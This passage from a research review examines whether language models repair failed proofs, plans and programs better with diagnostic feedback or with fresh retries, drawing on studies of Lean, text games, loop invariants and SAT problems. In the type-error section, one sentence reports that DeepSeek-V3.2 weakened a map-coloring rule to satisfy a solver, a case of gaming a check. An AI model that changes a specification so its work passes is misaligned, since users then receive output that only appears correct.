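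The judge rejected about half of all revisions, even in searches that eventually succeeded. The researchers take this as a sign that revisions often make a proof worse, but the judge is a language model and may be wrong. When they replaced the judge with a random choice, the success rate fell from 59.3% to 57.2% and the cost rose slightly. Without a confidence interval, this gap is weak evidence that the judge chose well. A random choice also keeps the earlier proof about half the time, so the comparison does not show how an ordinary loop that always continues from the newest attempt would perform.

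The paper also reports that, among successes that followed a decision by the judge, 39.5% came after the judge had kept the earlier proof instead of the latest revision. This doesn't show that keeping the earlier proof helped. The judge kept it about half the time, so we would expect a figure near 50% if its decisions made no difference. Success was, if anything, somewhat more common after the judge accepted a revision.

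The evidence on starting points is more convincing. For nine theorems, the researchers ran the repair loop five times from each of several failed proofs. The number of rounds needed varied more between starting proofs (standard deviation 3.4) than between runs from the same proof (2.4). For one theorem, some failed proofs usually led to a correct one within a few rounds, while others rarely did within 32. This supports Verma's argument that the harm from anchoring depends on how good the failed attempt is.

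### What to put in the next prompt

The simplest remedy is to leave the failed attempt out of the prompt. Fresh retries did best with Verma's two smaller models and tied for the best result in İşcan's first study, with much shorter prompts. But they require some randomness in the model's answers. When Gumaan deleted failed calls from an agent's history under greedy decoding, the agent repeated those calls verbatim 2.6 times as often as with the full record, because the deletion restored the prompt that had produced them.

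A second option is to omit the attempt and keep the diagnostic. This removed most of the harm in the long Lean loops, but İşcan's models solved only 15 cases with the diagnostic alone, compared with 26 with fresh retries. Fresh retries solved 23 cases that the diagnostic did not, and the diagnostic solved 12 that fresh retries did not, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.09). Removing the failed program is therefore not enough to make a diagnostic useful, even when the diagnostic includes the expected outputs.

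Summarizing the failed attempt keeps some information about the failure without giving the model text to copy. Gumaan replaced each failed call with a short description, such as the name of the tool and a note that one argument had the wrong format. This removed 76% of the increase in the model's tendency to repeat the call, and exact copies under greedy decoding almost disappeared. Leaving the call in place and telling the model not to repeat it did not reduce repetition. For Lean, AxProverBase similarly keeps short notes, which worked better than a history of complete attempts.

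To write a lesson, the model has to interpret the failure as well as describe it. In Ye and colleagues' first experiment, the success rate was 1.7 points lower for retries with a lesson than for retries with the transcript (interval −8.7 to +4.9), and writing the lesson took an extra call to the model. But only 3 of 67 successful retries with a lesson failed other tests in the full suite, so a lesson may be less likely to encourage narrow fixes. Verma's models also had to explain their failures, but they still saw the failed program, which may be why the explanations only partly reduced the copying.

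Restarting is a compromise in which the loop tries to repair an attempt for a while and then discards it. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) describes the case for restarting with a simple model. Suppose a task takes ten steps, each with a 2% chance of error in a clean prompt and a 10% chance when the prompt contains a failed attempt. A clean attempt then succeeds 82% of the time, compared with 35% for one that follows a failure in the same prompt. The calculation assumes the failed attempt causes the extra errors, but in real data some of the drop would occur anyway because the tasks left to retry tend to be harder.

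The best time to restart is also unclear. The Lean search system solved 48% of a set of test theorems when it restarted after a run of rejections had used one twelfth of its revision budget. It solved 60% when it waited for a quarter of the budget, 54% for a third, and 60% for half. Restarting too early probably discards proofs that the system could have repaired, but the differences among the longer waits look like chance.

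## Which messages, tasks and models make feedback pay

A diagnostic is worth including if it raises the chance of success enough to justify the extra text and computation. The increase depends on whether the message contains information the model lacks and whether the model uses it.

### Locations and alternatives

*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* compares four messages about the same kind of failure. Two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, played 50 text games, each with three rooms and a two-step quest. The model wrote a plan of up to four commands, and a program ran it from the start of the game. If the plan failed, the model received a message along with its rejected plan and tried again, with at most four plans in total.

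In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the game rejected the second command. The raw error showed only that "Command 1" (counting from zero) was not admissible. A fuller message gave the position and the rejected command. The fullest messages also listed up to 12 commands the game would have allowed at that point, including "take spork from type 4 chest". The model used that command in its next plan and won.

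| Message after a rejected plan | Games won by Qwen (of 50) | Games won by Llama (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 14 | 8 |
| Location and rejected command | 18 | 9 |
| Location, rejected command and alternatives, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same information in labeled fields | 36 | 29 |

The location and the rejected command made little difference on their own. Adding the alternatives raised success by 36 points for Qwen (95% interval 20 to 52) and 40 for Llama (26 to 54). The models won about as many games with labeled fields as with prose. First plans succeeded in similar numbers of games in all four conditions (8 to 11 for Qwen and 6 to 8 for Llama), so most of the gap came from the retries. Qwen won 6 of the 42 games it had first failed when it received raw errors, and 27 of 41 when it received the alternatives in labeled fields.

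All four conditions had the same limit on the number of plans, but none of them was a fresh retry. The main experiment also used greedy decoding, which makes a model more likely to repeat itself when the message is uninformative. On a subset of 15 games, raising the limit from four plans to eight did not increase the number of wins with raw errors. Raw errors also did worse than the alternatives when decoding included some randomness. At a temperature of 0.3, Qwen won 5 or 6 of 20 games with raw errors and 13 to 16 with the alternatives. Fresh attempts without the rejected plan might have done better than raw errors, but we can't tell by how much because the study didn't test them.

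### When a message supplies the answer

In a two-step quest, a list of legal commands is close to a solution. Once the player has gone east, picking at random from the 12 commands would find the winning one within three tries about a quarter of the time. Qwen did better than that, so it probably used the goal to choose. But the list also gave it the game's exact wording. Qwen had written "take spork", while the game's command also named the chest. Some of the gain may have come from seeing that wording, which the first prompt could have supplied.

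One way to separate a diagnosis from an answer is to ask whether writing the message requires the solution. The game engine can list the legal commands without the solution to the quest, but a teacher needs it to write "you should have taken the spork." The number of options left also matters, because a list with a single legal command gives away the next step even if the engine has no access to the solution. Similarly, a failure notice after a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question reveals more when fewer options remain.

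*ShannonProver*, the system for cryptographic proofs, works near this boundary. In one example, an agent chose the right lemma but left one of its arguments blank, and the proof assistant EasyCrypt rejected the step because it could not infer the argument. An ordinary error message would leave the agent to search the project's files for it. ShannonProver instead works out the argument from the current state of the proof and fills it in. This supplies part of the answer, but only the part that follows mechanically from the agent's choice of lemma. The agent still has to prove any unproved conditions that the lemma requires.

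A developer has no reason to withhold such help, since the verifier still checks the finished proof. An experimenter measuring how well a model uses diagnostics has to be more careful, because the more of the solution the message supplies, the more the success rate measures the program that wrote the message. At the extreme, that program could solve the problem without a model.

### How much detail an error message needs

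Designers of programming languages have usually kept error messages short, because people skim long ones and miss things. In *Type-Error Ablation and AI Coding Agents*, Krishnamurthi and Flatt (2026) tested whether AI agents benefit from more detail. They wrote programs in Shplait, a language that checks types before a program runs, and put one type error in each. A type error is a mismatch, such as using text where the program needs a number.

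A type checker infers types by unification, which requires different uses of the same value to agree, so it may detect a mismatch far from the mistake that caused it. The most detailed message in the experiment used the stack of comparisons that led to the conflict. The other conditions gave a nearby location, a minimal type error, or only the failures from a test suite.

More detailed messages improved the agents' repairs, and a type checker appeared to help more than test failures alone. When an agent fixed the type error, the program usually passed all its tests too, so the agents were correcting the program and not just getting rid of the error message. DeepSeek-V3.2, by contrast, weakened a map-coloring rule to satisfy a solver.

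These programs were correct apart from one planted error, so almost all of the failed attempt was worth keeping, which favors a message that locates the fault. A model that knows the programming language can also often work out the fix once it understands the conflict. In the text games, however, the model could learn where a plan had failed without learning which commands the game would accept.

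### Two studies of loop invariants

Program verification is a harder test. To prove something about a loop that may run any number of times, a verifier needs a loop invariant, a property that holds before the loop starts and after every pass. In an example from *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, a program starts with a = 0, j = 1 and some positive whole number m. While j is at most m, the program either adds 1 to a or subtracts 1 from a, with no way to predict which, and then adds 1 to j.

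The program claims that a ends up between −m and m. A suitable invariant is that a lies between −(j − 1) and j − 1, and that j lies between 1 and m + 1. The verifier checks three conditions:

1. The invariant holds at the start, when a = 0 and j = 1.
2. If it holds before a pass, it holds after that pass.
3. When the loop ends, the invariant implies the final claim. The loop ends when j > m, so j must be m + 1, and a must lie between −m and m.

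GPT-4o found nearly all of this invariant but left out the upper limit on j. The third condition then fails because the incomplete invariant allows the loop to end with m = 3, j = 10 and a = 9.

When the researchers told the model only that its invariants were correct but insufficient, it replaced the bound on a with the claim it was trying to prove. That claim doesn't work as an invariant, because a could equal m before a pass through the loop and exceed it afterward. Their tool, LORIS, instead has the model write a proof in English. A separate model session translates each step into a logical implication, and Z3 checks it. Z3 rejected the step from "j > m" to "j = m + 1". The model added the missing limit after it was told about this specific mistake.

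The researchers compared LORIS with two tools, LaM4Inv and Clause2Inv, that give the model counterexamples. Each tool ran five times on 460 programs, with the same limits on time and tokens. With GPT-4.1, LORIS succeeded in 93.1% of runs, LaM4Inv in 84.6% and Clause2Inv in 84.9%. A successful LORIS run used about 11,000 tokens on average, four times as many as Clause2Inv. The tools also differ in how they combine partial invariants, so the gap in success rates does not measure the effect of the message alone.

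LORIS had no fresh-retry condition, but its published counts allow a rough comparison. GPT-4.1's first answer was correct in 55% of runs, and at least one of five first answers was correct for 66% of the programs. A single run with feedback succeeded 93% of the time. Four more first answers added only 11 or 12 points, so a few more would probably not have raised the rate to 93%. However, the first prompt included an instruction not to explain the answer, while the feedback prompt included one to analyze the problem before answering. Some of the gain could come from the instruction to analyze, as it did with Qwen in Lean.

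OpenAI's o4-mini already reasons before it answers, so the instruction should matter less. Its first answer was correct in 30% of runs, and at least one of five first answers was correct for 70% of the programs. Runs with feedback succeeded 89% of the time, and the successful ones usually needed at most one round. This is fairly good evidence that the loop beats an equal number of fresh attempts. The evidence is weaker that it beats fresh attempts given equal compute, because each round also requires a written proof and a translation, and o4-mini's score was still rising quickly with more attempts.

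The feedback is also less reliable than a verifier's own message. In a manual check of 108 translated steps, 90 were faithful to the English. A bad translation can lead the model to try to fix a mistake it never made, although it cannot make the verifier accept a wrong invariant. Even accurate feedback on single steps may miss a larger misunderstanding. In one program, the branch that would make a variable negative can never run. GPT-4.1 assumed that it could, and after feedback it kept adjusting how it handled negative values instead of questioning that assumption.

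### Why raw counterexamples did not help

Raw counterexamples often made results worse in *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification*. Its system, VeriBMC, runs models of 7 to 120 billion parameters on local hardware. When the verifier rejects an invariant, VeriBMC splits the invariant into parts and checks each one. The next prompt lists which parts the verifier proved, disproved or could not decide.

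In the paper's example, a loop starts with x = 1 and an arbitrary y. While x is at most 10, it sets y to 10 − x and then adds 1 to x. The goal is to prove that y is less than 10 when the loop ends. A model proposes that y = 0 and that either x = 1 or x + y = 11. The verifier disproves the first part, since y can start at any value, and proves the second. When the loop ends, x is at least 11, so x + y = 11 and y is at most 0. The second part therefore completes the proof without another call to the model.

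A counterexample in which y starts at 5 would add almost nothing to the information that "y = 0" is false. The researchers think such traces lengthened the prompt without giving the model anything new to act on. That is plausible for small models, although Gemini 2.5 Flash handled much longer irrelevant text well in experiments by Gu and colleagues.

The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. LORIS identifies which inference was wrong, while a counterexample only shows a state that the invariant should have excluded. A model given m = 3, j = 10 and a = 9 could exclude that state by requiring j to be less than 10, without solving the problem. In the dialysis experiment, by contrast, many variables were true or false, so a counterexample could nearly reveal the answer. VeriBMC's prompts also included a compact summary of what had failed, so a counterexample could add less information.

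We can't tell from overall scores which kind of message is best. On 366 programs from four shared collections, the VeriBMC paper lists 356 solved by Clause2Inv, 351 by LORIS and 346 by VeriBMC's best configuration. Clause2Inv, which uses counterexamples, solved the most programs here but fewer than LORIS on the larger set. How a tool assembles the model's partial answers may matter as much as the feedback it gives the model.

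### Stronger and weaker models

LORIS led LaM4Inv by 5.9 points with GPT-4o-mini and by 8.5 with GPT-4.1, the stronger model. It was slightly behind Clause2Inv with GPT-4o-mini but 8.2 points ahead with GPT-4.1. A stronger model can get more from this kind of feedback because understanding a flaw in an argument and revising the invariant to match takes some skill.

In VeriBMC, by contrast, the weaker model gained more when the verifier took over part of the work. The full system finds simple invariants before it calls the model, and it keeps the correct parts of the model's proposals. Compared with a version that does neither, it solved 25 to 35 more programs with Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the run, but at most 3 more with GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B is much stronger and could already do that part of the work without help.

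Even capable models do not always use good feedback. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, all now well behind the best available. The models could try each problem up to ten times and saw all their earlier answers and the feedback on them. The feedback came from GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and, where available, a full solution. It explained what was wrong without revealing the final answer.

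With detailed feedback, Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, 8 problems more than with a bare failure notice. On GPQA it reached 96.5%, a gain of 10.6 points. This supports the view that the content of feedback matters, but the feedback came from a model with access to the solution, and a formal verifier usually has much less information.

On AIME, even the best models still finished 15 to 25 points below the score the researchers estimated for a model that used all the feedback. The researchers also had o4-mini classify the problems that the Claude models never solved. On the four datasets examined, o4-mini attributed 63% to 100% of these failures to the Claude models not using clear and accurate feedback, rather than to faults in the feedback. Some of these percentages are based on only a handful of problems.

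Repetition explains part of the shortfall. GPQA has four options, so a model that never repeated a rejected option would be right by its fourth answer. Maverick, told only that its answers were wrong, reached about 86% accuracy in up to ten attempts. On the remaining questions, it must have repeated rejected options or failed to give a readable answer. Raising the temperature in later rounds helped little. Results improved when Jiang and colleagues also drew 25 answers at a time and discarded any the model had already tried, but the models still fell short of the target. On multiple-choice questions, some of that improvement would come simply from eliminating wrong options.

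The researchers could not use the model's confidence, the familiarity of the subject or the number of reasoning steps to predict which problems the model would still get wrong after feedback. These problems differed between models, which suggests that switching models might sometimes work better than another round of feedback.

### When the model needs a different method

A model can also fail because it is using the wrong method, in which case another attempt with the same method is unlikely to help. Sourav and Balwani (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Trace*, found an example in logic problems that ask whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses. If the answer is yes, one assignment proves it. If the answer is no, the model has to rule out every assignment. For example, consider these four clauses:

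- A or B
- A or not B
- not A or B
- not A or not B

If A is true, the last two clauses require B to be both true and false. If A is false, the first two clauses require the same, so no assignment satisfies every clause.

On unsatisfiable problems, Llama3-70B tended to propose an assignment, check it carelessly and claim it was a solution. It was right on only 13.3% of the cases used for the follow-up test, in which Sourav and Balwani retested it on the 52 where it had wrongly claimed a solution. When given a generic retry prompt, which said that its answer might be incorrect and asked it to start again, the model corrected 6 (11.5%). That is close to the original success rate, as one would expect if the retry were just another sample. When given a proof-search prompt, with instructions to split the problem into cases and look for contradictions, it corrected 44 (84.6%).

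The proof-search prompt also included a hint that the formula "may be UNSAT" and an instruction to try to prove it. Every formula in the test was unsatisfiable, and the researchers graded only the final answer, so a model that always answered "unsatisfiable" would have scored 100%. The model did write more about contradictions after this prompt, so its approach probably changed somewhat. Testing the same prompt on satisfiable formulas would show how much of the gain came from better reasoning and how much from the hint.

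The proof-search prompt depended on no detail of the failed attempt except its claim that a solution existed. For this kind of failure, the useful message is about the method, and an ordinary diagnostic might even have worked less well. A checker could have correctly reported that the proposed assignment violated a particular clause, but that might have led the model to try another assignment.

It is unclear how far these weaknesses persist in late-2026 models. The November studies of Lean agents with GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 showed large gains from access to a verifier, but they did not isolate the effect of the message's content. A stronger model may make better use of a diagnostic, but it is also more likely to succeed on a fresh attempt, so its strength does not determine which is better.

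### A rule for choosing the next attempt

Suppose that a repair succeeds with probability q and costs c, while a fresh retry succeeds with probability p and costs d. The costs include reading the prompt, writing the answer and running the verifier. A loop that tries a repair first, and a fresh retry only if the repair fails, has an expected cost of c + (1 − q)d. The opposite order costs d + (1 − p)c. If the two outcomes are independent, both orders have the same overall chance of success, so the cheaper one is better. Repair should come first when

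q/c > p/d

In other words, the better next step is the one with the higher chance of success per unit of cost.

Suppose a fresh retry costs 3 cents and succeeds 12% of the time, while a repair costs 6 cents and succeeds 20% of the time. The retry yields 4 percentage points of success per cent spent, and the repair yields 3.3. If the second option is tried only when the first fails, the expected cost is 8.28 cents with the retry first and 8.40 with the repair first. At 6 cents, the repair would need a success rate above 24% to be worth trying first. If a better diagnostic raised the repair's success rate to 35% and its cost to 7 cents, it would yield 5 points per cent spent and should be tried first. The same calculation can compare two diagnostics, with the shorter one in place of the fresh retry.

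How feedback compares with fresh attempts depends on which resources the user counts. In Li and Li's Lean experiment, the comparison for Qwen changed considerably depending on whether input tokens were included. Deng and colleagues' step repairs looked worse when compared with generating extra candidates for the same running time. A user in a hurry may also prefer fresh attempts because they can run in parallel, which the rule doesn't account for.

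The rule also ignores how each attempt affects later ones. It would undervalue a failed repair if it left a proved lemma that made the next attempt easier, and overvalue it if it left a bad draft that the model kept copying. The rule also doesn't indicate when to give up, which depends on how much a solution is worth.

The most serious difficulty is that p and q differ between problems. An average p of 12% could mean that every failed problem has a 12% chance on the next try, or that 12% of them are almost certain to succeed and the rest have no chance. In the second case, one fresh retry would be worthwhile, but after it failed, p would be close to zero and even a repair that takes much more compute could be the better step. A loop should therefore use success rates measured on problems that have already failed as many times as the current one.

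Estimating those rates takes more data than many studies have. If 20 of 100 repairs succeed, the 95% interval for q runs from about 13% to 29%, which includes the 24% needed in the example. Narrowing the interval to about 4 points on either side would take nearly 400 failed problems.
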